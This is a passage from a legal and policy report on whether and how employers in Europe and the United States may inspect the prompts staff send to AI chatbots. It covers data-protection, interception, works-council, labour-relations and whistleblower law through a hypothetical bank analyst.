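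A proposed Article 88c would recognize developing and operating AI systems as a possible legitimate interest. Gramano and colleagues ask whether an employer could then train an AI system on what its employees say. An employer could also argue that running a scanner built on a language model counts as operating an AI system. The employer would still have to show that the processing was necessary and that employees' interests did not outweigh its own.

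### Bărbulescu v. Romania, applied to the analyst

Employees in Europe also have a right to respect for their private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The leading case on monitoring is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017.

Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer had banned personal use of company equipment and monitored his Yahoo Messenger account. When he said he had used the account only for work, the employer confronted him with a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and fiancée, and later dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights found by eleven votes to six that those courts had failed to protect his rights, according to its press release, *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). Among other errors,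 they had not determined whether the employer had warned him in advance that it might monitor his messages.

The Court did not forbid monitoring. It set out six factors for national courts to weigh. Suppose the bank has flagged the analyst's prompt containing the client file, and in the same chat history an investigator finds the question about antidepressants:

1. **Notice.** The employer should say clearly and in advance that it may monitor communications, and how. A rule against personal use is not enough, since Bărbulescu had signed one. The bank's notice should explain that software scans prompts and when a person may read them.
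2. **Extent.** The Court distinguishes the flow of communications from their content, and asks how much the employer monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results. A record that the analyst sent forty prompts on Tuesday concerns flow. Opening the chat history concerns content.
3. **Reasons.** Reading content needs a weightier justification. Protecting a client's finances is a strong one. Finding out whether the analyst wastes time is much weaker.
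4. **Less intrusive methods.** The bank should be able to explain why it could not simply block the prompt, or open only the flagged message.
5. **Consequences.** Courts look at what happened to the employee and whether the employer used the results for the purpose it had announced. If the bank announced a search for client data, it should not let the antidepressant question influence a promotion.
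6. **Safeguards.** The employer should not be able to read content unless it has told the employee beforehand that this could happen. The bank could also limit access to two or three investigators and log every chat they open.

On these factors, the bank would probably succeed if it had given notice and read only the flagged prompt. Its case would be much weaker if it had exported a year of chats to show that the analyst asked personal questions.

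It is hard to tell how intrusive the Court would consider software that scans every prompt but shows a person only a few. The software processes content, but no colleague sees most of it. The Court did not discuss such a system in its judgment. A court could reasonably treat it as less intrusive than the transcript in Bărbulescu's case, while still requiring notice and good reasons for the monitoring.

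### A works agreement cannot make unlawful inspection lawful

In Germany and several other countries, employers often negotiate a works agreement with the works council before they introduce monitoring software. Some have treated this agreement as a sufficient legal basis for monitoring, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *MK v K GmbH* (2024) that it is not sufficient on its own.

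A German company was testing Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and had agreed with its works council which employee data it could transfer to its parent company in the United States. The list included names, start dates and work email addresses. The chairman of the works council sued, saying the company had also transferred his salary details, tax number, marital status and private contact information. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked whether processing data under a works agreement had to satisfy the GDPR's general rules, and how closely judges could examine the agreement.

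The Court of Justice answered that the general rules apply in full, including the necessity requirement and the limits on special data. It accepted that employers and works councils usually know best what a workplace needs, but they may not compromise employees' protection for economic or practical reasons, and national courts must disregard any clause that does so. The German court later awarded the chairman €200, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*.

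Even if the works council agreed that the bank could store every prompt for five years, the analyst could ask a judge whether five years was necessary. A works agreement can still add protection, for example by requiring a council member to be present when an investigator opens a chat.

### France's private label, and recent penalties

In *Bărbulescu*, the French government told the European Court of Human Rights that French courts presume anything on an employer's equipment to be professional unless the employee has clearly marked it as personal. The employer may monitor professional material to a reasonable degree after giving notice. To see material marked personal, it can ask a court to send a bailiff.

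An analyst in Paris might therefore title a chat "Personal" and expect the bank not to open it. But an employee who wanted to hide a client file could use the same title. The bank could run its automated scan on every chat but forbid staff to open those marked personal without a further step. The ICO similarly asks employers whether their systems let workers mark emails as private.

No regulator appears to have published a fine for inspecting employees' AI prompts, but several recent decisions concern similar conduct:

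- France's regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024 over software that measured inactivity and took regular screenshots of employees' computers.
- Spain's regulator fined a company €200,000 for making drivers install work apps on their own phones that collected more data than the job required, according to Baker McKenzie. A bank that wanted inspection software on private phones would face the same objection.
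- Spain also fined FC Barcelona for using face and voice recognition without an impact assessment, Ius Laboris reports.
- Italy's regulator issued a warning about an AI plugin that analyzed the sentiment of employees' workplace messages.
- Denmark's regulator seriously criticized a dental practice that secretly recorded conversations with an employee in case of a lawsuit. The practice had no concrete sign at the time that the employee planned one.

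The Danish decision is directly relevant to employers that want to archive all prompts as possible evidence, because a general worry about future lawsuits may not be enough to justify this. These penalties are small compared with the maximum GDPR fine, which is €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ogletree Deakins' *European Court Of Justice Ruling On Works Agreements* (2025).

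The UK rules may change. The ICO is reviewing its guidance after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the government has asked for views on whether to regulate workplace monitoring technology further.

### Who is the controller?

The GDPR gives most duties to the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. One company can be a processor for some activities and a controller for others.

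| Activity | Likely controller | Likely processor | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank inspects prompts itself | Bank | None | Little |
| A vendor scans prompts for the bank | Bank | Vendor | Whether the vendor also uses the prompts for itself |
| The provider answers prompts on an enterprise account | Bank | Provider or cloud company | Little |
| The provider looks for misuse on that account | Bank or provider | Provider, if the bank is the controller | Who really decides the purpose |
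| The provider stores chats in a personal account | Provider | None | Whether the bank remains responsible for client data in them |

The ICO regards a hired monitoring company as a processor in most cases, but says the company is likely to become a controller if it uses the data for its own purposes. A vendor that trained its detection software on the bank's prompts to sell a better product to other customers would probably become a controller. It would then need its own legal basis for using the analyst's words, and the bank would need one for handing them over.

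The provider's misuse monitoring is harder to classify. The provider is arguably a controller because it sets the purpose of the monitoring. Anthropic decides which activity its usage policy forbids, which models require stored prompts and how long to keep flagged material. A customer cannot instruct it to ignore cyberattacks. If Anthropic is a controller for this work, it must directly inform the analyst and honor their access rights.

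However, processors have their own security duties under the GDPR and may choose technical methods for meeting them. A provider can argue that by buying a service that includes abuse monitoring, the bank instructed the provider to carry it out. Anthropic describes its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards this way, with Anthropic or the cloud company as processor. The argument is stronger when the customer holds the records and reviews the flags.

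A contract can assign the roles, but regulators and courts look at who actually makes the decisions. The provider could well have one role when it runs a security scan to protect the bank's own account and another when it uses the bank's prompts to investigate attacks on other customers.

With a personal account, the provider decides how to store and use the chats. The bank is still responsible for the client file because it was the controller of that information before the analyst pasted it. It may have to treat the upload as a data breach.

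### The United States: consent and ownership of the system

#### Reading work accounts

The two most important federal laws are the Wiretap Act, which covers intercepting communications in transit, and the Stored Communications Act, which covers retrieving them from storage.

Under the Wiretap Act, anyone who intentionally intercepts an electronic communication can face up to five years in prison (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023). Organizations can be fined up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. The law could cover a proxy that decrypts and reads prompts on their way to ChatGPT, but employers have two main exceptions.

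The first exception is consent. One party's prior consent is enough unless the interception is meant to further a crime or a civil wrong. Employers usually obtain consent by having staff acknowledge a monitoring policy, though in Europe such an acknowledgment carries little weight. The policy's wording is still important, because an employee who agreed to "network monitoring" may dispute having agreed to let the employer decrypt private chats.

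Another exception lets the staff of companies that provide a communication service intercept messages when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the company's rights or property. A bank could rely on this exception to scan its own network for security threats, but it would be harder to use it to justify reading chats to assess an analyst's performance. A further provision, on equipment used in the ordinary course of business, dates from the era of telephone monitoring and fits web proxies poorly.

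For chats that the bank retrieves afterwards, the Stored Communications Act, U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, forbids access to a communication service without authorization, but exempts access that the service's provider has authorized. If the bank uses Anthropic's Compliance API, Anthropic has authorized the access, so the bank has a strong defense. Anthropic must also have permission to release the text. Under the Act, that permission can come from the person who wrote the text or, for companies that store or process data for customers, from the subscriber, which here is the bank. Courts have not settled which of the Act's categories, if any, a chatbot service belongs to, so it is safer to have the employee's consent as well.

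#### Opening a personal account

Suppose the analyst has left a personal Claude account open on a work laptop, and a manager reads the old chats. The chats are stored on Anthropic's servers, in an account the bank doesn't pay for, and neither Anthropic nor the analyst has authorized the manager to enter it. If this access violates the Stored Communications Act, the maximum penalty for a first offense is one year in prison, or five if the purpose was commercial advantage or another aim listed in the statute.

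Email cases suggest how a court might respond. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a federal court in New York found that an employer had violated the Act by using login details saved on a company computer to read a former employee's personal email. The employer's policy denied staff any privacy on its equipment but did not authorize the employer to enter accounts held by outside email companies.

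The bank has safer options. It can block personal AI accounts or, if its policy clearly mentions them, scan what leaves its own laptops. If it is already in a lawsuit with the analyst, it can ask the court to order the analyst to produce the relevant chats.

#### State notice laws

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring:

| State | What the employer must do | Maximum civil penalty |
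|---|---|---|
| New York | Give written notice on hiring, get an acknowledgment and post the notice at work | $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second, $3,000 for each later one |
| Connecticut | Give prior written notice, which the employer can do by posting it where staff will see it | The same amounts |
| Delaware | Show a notice each day staff use the system, or give one notice that the employee acknowledges | $100 per violation |

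All three laws cover internet use broadly enough to include AI prompts typed into a website. They require notice but do not require the monitoring to be necessary, so a bank in New York could comply by disclosing that it stores every prompt. New York and Delaware also exempt some processes that manage the type or volume of traffic to maintain or protect a computer system, if they do not target an individual. An automated filter might qualify for this exemption, but exporting the analyst's chats would not.

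#### California

California comes closest to the European approach. The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employee data at larger businesses since January 2023. Employers must say what they collect and how long they will keep it, and their use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate. Employees can ask to see, correct and delete their data, subject to exceptions. The Act covers the bank's records of the analyst's own conduct, but it exempts much of the bank's client data because a federal financial privacy law already covers that data.

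The California Invasion of Privacy Act requires the consent of every party before someone reads a communication in transit or records a confidential one. People can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. On an enterprise account, the employee can consent through the bank's policy and the model provider can consent through its contract. If the bank's proxy decrypts a chat on a personal account, the provider may not have consented, and it is unclear whether a court would treat the provider as a party whose consent is required.

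The inspection vendor also creates a risk under this law. California courts disagree about whether a vendor counts as an outside eavesdropper merely because it could use the captured text for its own purposes. A contract that forbids such use therefore helps the bank under both California law and the GDPR.

#### Cases on AI prompts in 2026

Courts do not appear to have published a ruling yet on an employer that intercepted its employees' prompts. The closest interception case is against a provider. In May 2026, a California resident sued OpenAI, alleging that tracking code on its website passed ChatGPT queries and identifying information to Meta and Google. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) calls the complaint one of the first of its kind in federal court. Futurism's *Privacy Who?* reports that the complaint relies on both the California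 Invasion of Privacy Act and the federal wiretap law. If the court treats a prompt as a protected communication, employees could cite the ruling against employers, although most employers would still have consent as a defense.

Other cases concern whether prompts can be used as evidence. Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?* describes a Michigan woman who represented herself in a discrimination suit against her former employer. The company asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, including her ChatGPT prompts. The court refused the request because it considered the material protected preparation for the case. In *Heppner*, by contrast, the judge had denied protection to a defendant who used Claude on his own initiative.

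The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* points out that prompts an employee wrote before any lawsuit are likely to get less protection, particularly if they record names, dates and statements. Employers face the same exposure. Wilentz's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* (2026) imagines a supervisor who asks a chatbot how to "document a problem employee before firing her" and has to hand over the exchange in the employee's discrimination suit. A complete archive of staff prompts would preserve many such exchanges.

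### From usage counts to full transcripts

An employer can choose among four broad levels of inspection:

| Level | What the employer obtains | Position in Europe | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage counts | Which AI tools staff use, when and how often | Easiest to justify, especially without names | Few federal limits; some states require notice |
| Automated blocking without storage | A decision to allow or stop each prompt | The approach regulators favor, with notice and an impact assessment | Consent advisable, because the scan may count as interception |
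| Flagged excerpts | The passages that broke a rule, seen by a few reviewers | Defensible with narrow rules and short retention | Generally lawful on work accounts with a clear policy |
| Full transcripts | Every prompt and reply | Hard to justify for all staff; easier for a specific investigation or legal duty | Often lawful on work accounts with notice; stricter in California |

The levels are less distinct in practice. Usage counts linked to names can be revealing. For example, an employer can infer something about an employee from a record of late-night visits to a therapy chatbot, without reading the chats. Blocking may also preserve more than the employer intends, since a message blocked on claude.ai stays in the conversation.

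A European bank could reasonably block client data automatically for all staff, keep flagged excerpts for a few weeks, and let a named investigator open a full chat only after recording the reason. An American bank could lawfully collect much more on its own accounts, but it would have to protect the archive and search it whenever somebody sued.

An employer may be justified in keeping fuller records of an agent's work than of chats. If an agent has changed entries in the client database, the bank needs to know which ones, and a list of the agent's tool calls reveals less about the analyst's private life than a chat history would. The bank could keep that list longer than the surrounding conversation if its software can separate the two.

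## What say do workers and their representatives have?

Privacy law mostly protects employees as individuals, who can complain or sue once their employer is reading their prompts. Labor law can give staff a say as a group before the monitoring starts. In Germany, elected staff representatives can stop an employer from introducing software that monitors prompts, and in France the employer must consult them first. Most US employers can decide alone, but they may not use monitoring to interfere with employees who act together over pay or conditions.

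### Germany: agreement before the software goes live

Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. But Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* cites research by an institute close to employers that found only 7% of workplaces have one. These are mainly large workplaces, so the councils still represent about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996.

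Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The courts read "intended" broadly. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel et al., 2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, explains that the rule covers any device objectively capable of monitoring, whatever the employer plans to do with it. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court refused to exempt trivial cases when it ruled on an attendance list kept in a spreadsheet.

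Prompt inspection software clearly meets this test, but an ordinary AI assistant can too. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot writing meeting minutes that let others trace who said what. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a paper from a textile employers' association, accepts that introducing AI at work therefore regularly requires the council's agreement.

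At the bank's Frankfurt office, the process would look like this:

1. The bank tells the works council what it plans to install, early enough for the council to influence the plan. The council can bring in an outside expert on AI without proving that it needs one, though the two sides still have to agree on the person and the cost.
2. They negotiate a works agreement that says what the software may record and who may see it.
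3. If they cannot agree, either side can call a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Its decision binds both.
4. If the bank starts scanning without an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a labor court to stop it.

The council therefore has a strong right to delay and shape the software, but the committee can overrule it. If an employer skips the process, a court may suspend a system already in use or find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). A council elected after the software went live can claim the same right.

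#### The Hamburg decision on ChatGPT

The first German ruling on generative AI and works councils favored the employer. A global medical technology company had published guidelines on its intranet that allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools. Use was voluntary, and employees had to open and pay for private accounts, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The group works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to make the company prohibit the tools, and the court refused on January 16, 2024.

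Two lawyers at Littler summarize the court's reasons in an article for SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. The company had not installed ChatGPT on its equipment or provided accounts, and it could not monitor private accounts. The court accepted that browser records might count as a monitoring device, but the company already had an agreement with the group works council on browsers. The council also relied on its right to agree rules on staff conduct, under no. 1 of the same section. The court held that the guidelines only told employees how to do their work, which the employer can decide alone.

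OpenAI may well have recorded what the employees typed. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024) explains that the court was concerned with the pressure people feel when their employer can watch them, and that the employer was not watching in this case.

This rule gives employers an awkward incentive to have workers use private accounts. A bank that buys enterprise accounts and scans prompts for client data must first negotiate with its works council. A bank that tells its analysts to use their own accounts does not have to negotiate, even though it will not know what they paste. Keßenich's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils* notes that private accounts avoid the need for an agreement, but still advises employers to allow only company accounts because confidential information could leak from private ones. The result is easier to defend given that the rule is meant to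 protect employees from surveillance by their employer, not to protect the bank's confidential information.

Freshfields thinks the ruling applies only if the employer receives no usage data and could not get any by arrangement with the provider, so a promise not to look at the data is not enough. On that view, a bank with enterprise accounts needs an agreement even if it leaves Anthropic's Compliance API switched off, because an administrator could switch it on at any time.

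| What the bank does | What it can learn about an employee | Is the council's agreement needed under no. 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Lets staff use private accounts and logs nothing | Nothing | No, if other courts follow Hamburg |
| Lets staff use private accounts, but its network logs visits to AI sites | Who visited which site, and when | Yes, unless an existing agreement covers the logs |
| Buys enterprise accounts and leaves the compliance records off | Nothing yet, but it can change the setting | Very probably |
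| Scans prompts and blocks client data | At least which employee set off an alert, if the system records it | Yes |

The Hamburg ruling came from a first-instance court in urgent proceedings, so other courts may decide differently. Its emphasis on where the software was installed looks weak, because in 2016 the Federal Labour Court gave a works council a say over visitor comments on an employer's Facebook page even though the page ran on Facebook's servers. It did so because customers could comment on individual employees' performance. Covington is also more cautious than the Hamburg court about conduct rules, and warns employers that clear rules on how staff use AI may need the works council's agreement.

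#### A later ruling and a stalled reform

Works councils often want an agreement to specify where the employer stores personal data and when it deletes them. Gehrmann and colleagues report that on December 5, 2024, the Regional Labour Court in Hesse ruled that data protection law does not fall under the council's right in no. 6. A council can still ask for a deletion period and the bank can accept one, but the council may be unable to use the conciliation committee to impose one.

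This matters for prompts because the deletion period determines how far back a manager can read. If the bank keeps chats for only 30 days, nobody can search last year's for evidence against an employee. A council could argue that such a period limits monitoring as well as protecting data, and so belongs under no. 6 after all. The Federal Labour Court might have to settle that.

The right itself may also change. On July 2, 2026, Germany's governing coalition published *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), which contains 34 measures. In one of them, the coalition promises to make it simpler and quicker to introduce software and updates while respecting works councils' rights, and asks employers and unions to suggest how. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) noted a few days later that there were no concrete legislative proposals yet.

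In September the main employers' association, the BDA, asked that employers be allowed to act alone in particularly urgent cases until the two sides agree or the committee decides. The metalworkers' union IG Metall objected the next day, saying that works councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026). *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that by December employers and unions had agreed a common position on AI's opportunities for the economy, but not on the role of co-determination.

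### France: consultation first, even for a pilot

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their social and economic committee, the elected staff body, before they introduce new technology or a means of monitoring employees. The committee gives an opinion, normally within a month, or within two months if it appoints an expert. The employer can then go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

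A court can still stop an employer that does not wait for the consultation to finish. In February 2025, a judge in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled against a company that had begun piloting several AI tools before its committee had given an opinion. The company said it was only experimenting, but the judge found that it had started to implement the tools because employees were already using them. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation was over and awarded the committee €5,000 in provisional damages.

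In Anthropic's "shadow mode", inspection software blocks nothing but still checks real employees' prompts from the first day. If a bank ran such a test in Paris before consulting the committee, a judge could well treat it like the Nanterre pilot.

### Italy: agreement for monitoring tools, with an exception for work tools

Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 limits the use of tools that allow an employer to monitor staff remotely. The employer may install them only to meet organizational or production needs, ensure safety at work or protect company assets. It also needs an agreement with union representatives or, if they refuse, permission from the labor inspectorate.

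A 2015 reform in Italy exempted the tools employees use to do their jobs from the Article 4 procedure. A Claude account that an analyst uses to write credit memos looks like such a tool. A scanner that reads what the analyst types does not help write the memo, so it probably needs an agreement. The Italian data protection authority made a similar distinction for email in 2024. It said employers could generally keep the technical records of messages, such as sender and time, for up to 21 days to run the system, but would normally need the Article 4 procedure to keep them longer. A bank that stored records of AI use for a year could expect the same requirement.

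Italian law is less strict about how employers use the data a tool collects. An employer that has installed the tool lawfully, told staff how it will monitor them and complied with privacy law can use the data for any purpose connected with the job, including discipline. Many works councils in Germany would try to rule that out in the agreement.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act gives workers fewer rights over monitoring than German law does, but it applies throughout the EU and in companies without a works council. Its most relevant duty is in Article 26(7), which requires employers to tell affected employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, once the Act's rules for such systems apply. Employers do not need their agreement. Covington says that employers who fail to inform them may face fines, though Freshfields found it unclear whether the article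 creates a separate duty or relies on existing national rules. The Act leaves stronger national rights in place.

#### When inspection software is high-risk

The list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behavior of workers, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. Whether a scanner belongs on the list depends on what it is for:

- A filter that looks for nine-digit numbers is probably not an AI system under the Act at all, because it follows rules that people wrote in full.
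- A trained classifier that blocks client data, and keeps no record of the employee, is an AI system. But it judges a piece of text, so there is a good argument that it does not evaluate a worker.
- A product that gives each employee a risk score based on months of prompts comes much closer. It evaluates behavior, and the score could lead to discipline.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify, so the vendor of a risk score could hardly use the exemption.

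An employer can also turn an ordinary scanner into a high-risk system. Suppose the bank buys a scanner sold only for stopping leaks, and a manager uses its alerts to rank analysts by how carefully they work. The Act treats an organization that changes a system's purpose in this way as the system's provider, so the bank would take on a provider's duties, including preparing technical documentation and running a risk management system, in addition to its duties as a deployer.

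#### Emotion recognition and text

Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban usually does not cover software that labels a prompt as "angry" or "stressed", because the Act defines emotion recognition as drawing conclusions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, analyzing the content of a text falls outside the ban.

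The same guidelines treat the way a person types as biometric data, so the ban would cover software that infers stress from the analyst's typing speed and rhythm, but not from the words themselves. The ban could also cover software that analyzes employees' tone of voice when they speak to an AI system. Analyzing the mood of written prompts may still break data protection law, and a product that does this to evaluate employees would probably be high-risk.

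### The United States: the right to act together

US employers have no works councils, and most private-sector employees have no union. Where employees do have a union, the employer normally has to bargain with it before introducing monitoring that could lead to discipline. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law in the private sector, applied this duty to hidden cameras in 1997, and the same reasoning should cover software that reads employees' prompts.

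The National Labor Relations Act also protects employees without a union. They have the right to act together to improve their pay and conditions, and an employer may not interfere with this right or punish them for using it. The Act excludes supervisors, managers and public employees. Under the Board's case law, an employer can break the law by spying on protected activity or by giving employees the impression that it is doing so.

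An employer that scans every prompt for account numbers is unlikely to break this rule. It would probably break it by adding "union" and "bonus" to the search terms after hearing that staff were unhappy, because that singles out protected activity. The same is true if a manager told an analyst, "I saw what you asked Claude about the pay scale," because that suggests to everyone that the employer is watching for such activity.

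#### Is a prompt "concerted"?

The Act protects concerted activity, so a worker with a purely personal complaint may have no protection. This rule is hard to apply to prompts because an AI system is not a colleague. Under the Board's established test, one person's action counts if it is meant to start, prepare or bring about group action. An analyst who asks Claude to draft a message inviting the team to compare bonuses is probably protected, even before sending it, but one who asks only whether their own bonus was miscalculated probably is not.

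The bank should still be careful about dismissing the second analyst. In 2011 the Board ruled in *Parexel International* that an employer broke the law by dismissing a woman to prevent her from discussing pay with colleagues, even though she had not yet done anything the law protected.

Employers have considerable control over their own systems. In 2019 the Board decided in *Caesars Entertainment* that employees generally have no right under the Act to use their employer's email for organizing. A bank could argue that the same rule applies to its AI accounts and limit them to work. It would have to enforce the limit evenly, so it could not punish employees for asking the AI about unions while letting them use it to plan holidays.

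#### The Board's changing position

In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, proposed a stricter approach to electronic monitoring. An employer would have been presumed to break the law if its monitoring as a whole tended to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. Even if the employer's needs outweighed that effect, it would normally have had to tell staff what technology it used and why. The Board never adopted the proposal, and acting general counsel William Cowen withdrew it in February 2025.

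That left the older rules on surveillance and *Stericycle*, a 2023 decision on employers' written policies. Under *Stericycle*, a policy is presumed unlawful if an employee could reasonably read it as a threat to protected activity. The employer can rebut that presumption by showing that a narrower policy would not meet a legitimate and substantial need. "We may review any AI conversation for any reason" is easier to challenge than "software scans prompts for client data, and two named investigators may open a flagged prompt."

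The Board has changed its test for workplace policies twice since 2017, so *Stericycle* may not last. The Board does not appear to have decided a case yet in which an employer read its employees' AI prompts.

#### State bills

States have tried to go further than the notice laws in New York, Connecticut and Delaware, with little success so far. In 2025, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 7), which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad. Two other California bills did not pass that year. AB 1221 would have required advance written notice of surveillance tools and restricted their use, and AB 1331 would have limited monitoring of workers on breaks or off duty.

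California's privacy regulator did adopt rules in 2025 that cover some of the same issues. From January 2027, larger businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about employees, including dismissals, must notify them beforehand and in some cases let them opt out. These requirements would apply to a bank that let software choose whom to dismiss, but probably not to one that only blocked account numbers.

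### Prompts about wrongdoing

Suppose an analyst suspects that the bank is hiding bad loans. The analyst pastes a client file into the bank's Claude account and asks whether this could be fraud and how to report it. The scanner flags the client data, and the alert goes to a manager who approved the loans.

The law protects whistleblowers mainly once they make a report. Asking an AI system is not a report under the EU's whistleblower directive, and US laws generally require the person to tell a regulator, a supervisor or someone else with the power to act. The analyst could therefore be exposed during the days spent deciding whether to speak up. After a report, an employee who is penalized does not have to prove the connection under the EU directive, because the employer must show that it had other grounds. If the bank dismissed the analyst for the upload a week after the report, it would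 need to explain why it did not dismiss others for similar uploads.

The bank can reduce this risk by sending flagged prompts about suspected misconduct to a compliance officer outside the manager's reporting line. But software that looks for such prompts to redirect them also produces a list of possible whistleblowers. It may be safer to let no manager see the raw alerts and have a small central team sort them.

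### Dismissing someone on the basis of AI logs

An employer whose logs show a serious leak will usually want to act on them. Most employees in the United States work "at will", so their employers can dismiss them over a prompt unless the dismissal breaks a contract or a specific law, such as one on discrimination, retaliation or protected activity.

German courts look more closely at how the employer got the evidence. In a 2017 case, an employer had installed software on a web developer's computer that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The Federal Labour Court refused to consider the records because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach when it began monitoring. Storing every prompt analysts write in case something turns up clearly resembles this, although prompts reveal less than keystrokes and staff may know about the storage.

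The court has been more willing to accept evidence from open monitoring. In 2023 it decided that an employer could use footage from a visible camera at a factory gate to prove that a worker had deliberately cheated on his hours, even if the filming did not fully comply with data protection law. It added that a works agreement cannot stop a court from considering such evidence. A clause that forbids the bank to use prompt logs for discipline may therefore bind the bank toward the works council, but a court could still consider the logs. The bank must also hear the works council before any dismissal, or the dismissal is void. France's highest civil court decided in December 2023 that judges may admit even unlawfully obtained evidence if it is indispensable to proving the case and the intrusion is proportionate.

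AI logs can also mislead. Anthropic's hooks resend the whole conversation each time, so one account number pasted by mistake can set off a new alert with every later message, and someone counting alerts might mistake one violation for twelve. An agent may also open a file the employee never asked for, and a log entry under the employee's name would not by itself show whether the employee or the agent chose to open it. Before deciding, an employer should give the employee the surrounding conversation and a chance to explain.

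### Security logs as a measure of productivity

Managers soon take an interest in an archive built for security, because it shows when an analyst started work, how many prompts they sent and how often they asked for help with basic tasks. Under the GDPR, an employer generally cannot collect data to stop leaks and then use it to rank staff. In Germany this use would probably need a new agreement with the works council, and in Italy its legality would depend on what the employer told staff beforehand. American employers usually have more freedom, unless a union contract or California's privacy law limits it.

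Prompt counts are also a poor measure of work. An analyst who gets a good memo in two prompts looks less active than a colleague who needs twenty. If staff learn that the bank counts prompts, they can send more. If they learn that it treats questions as signs of weakness, they have a reason to ask those questions on their own phones, where the bank's scanner cannot protect the client file.

### Why employers want inspection, and what they agree to

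Employers have a good case for inspecting prompts. The bank owes its clients confidentiality and may have to prove to a regulator what happened to their data. It cannot meet these duties just by trusting its staff, because a careful analyst can still paste the wrong file and a thief can use an honest analyst's account. Inspection can also protect staff, since it may stop a human resources manager from uploading details of a colleague's medical leave or show that an AI agent, not an analyst, deleted a record.

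While the bank and its works council negotiate over the scanner, the bank must either keep AI away from its staff or let them use it unscanned. The BDA's complaint that co-determination holds up new tools is therefore partly justified for security software. One of its proposed remedies is to let employers decide alone in urgent cases, which would be safer with a short time limit and a ban on using the data for anything else. Negotiations also go faster when the employer has already decided what it does not need to see.

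Works agreements on IT systems in general are becoming more common as AI spreads, according to *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Several organizations offer templates for agreements on AI, including the Bavarian employers' association vbw (*Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI*, 2026) and HUMAINE, a research center in Bochum (*Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, 2026). The vbw template excludes senior executives, whom the Works Constitution Act does not cover, so the bank would need separate rules for some of the people with access to its most sensitive files.

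Grasy, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a handbook for IG Metall's works councils, lists tools that councils already use in IT agreements: catalogues of permitted data, rules on who has access, limits on connections between systems, and a ban on everything that the agreement does not expressly allow. The union wants agreements to rule out the use of AI to monitor performance or behavior. Applied to prompt inspection, terms of this kind might read as follows:

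| Term | What it could say at the bank | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | The software may look only for client data, stolen accounts and attacks | Whether the bank may act on something else it finds by chance |
| No performance use | Managers may not use prompts or counts to appraise, rank or promote staff | Whether a leak is a matter of security or of performance |
| Two-person access | An investigator may open a chat only together with a works council member or data protection officer | Who stands in at two in the morning during an attack |
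| Access log | The council can check who opened which chat and why | Whether the provider's own staff appear in the log |
| Change clause | New detection features stay off until the council has reviewed them | What happens when a vendor switches one on without asking |

Two-person access, known as the four-eyes principle, is common in German IT agreements. It suits investigations better than emergencies, so the bank might let one investigator lock an account immediately but require a second person before anyone reads the chats.

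American unions have won comparable limits on other technology. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS prohibits firing a driver based solely on GPS tracking data, unless the driver was dishonest. A similar clause for AI logs would let the bank investigate an alert but require other evidence, such as the analyst's account or the file's access history, before it dismissed anyone.

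## How do published frameworks and contracts divide the duties?

A works agreement binds the bank and its staff, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Frameworks and contracts divide the work between the bank and its suppliers. The frameworks are advice published by industry groups, companies and researchers, and they give model providers a substantial share of the duties. The contracts, which can be enforced, leave most of the possible losses with the customer.

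### The cloud model and where it stops fitting

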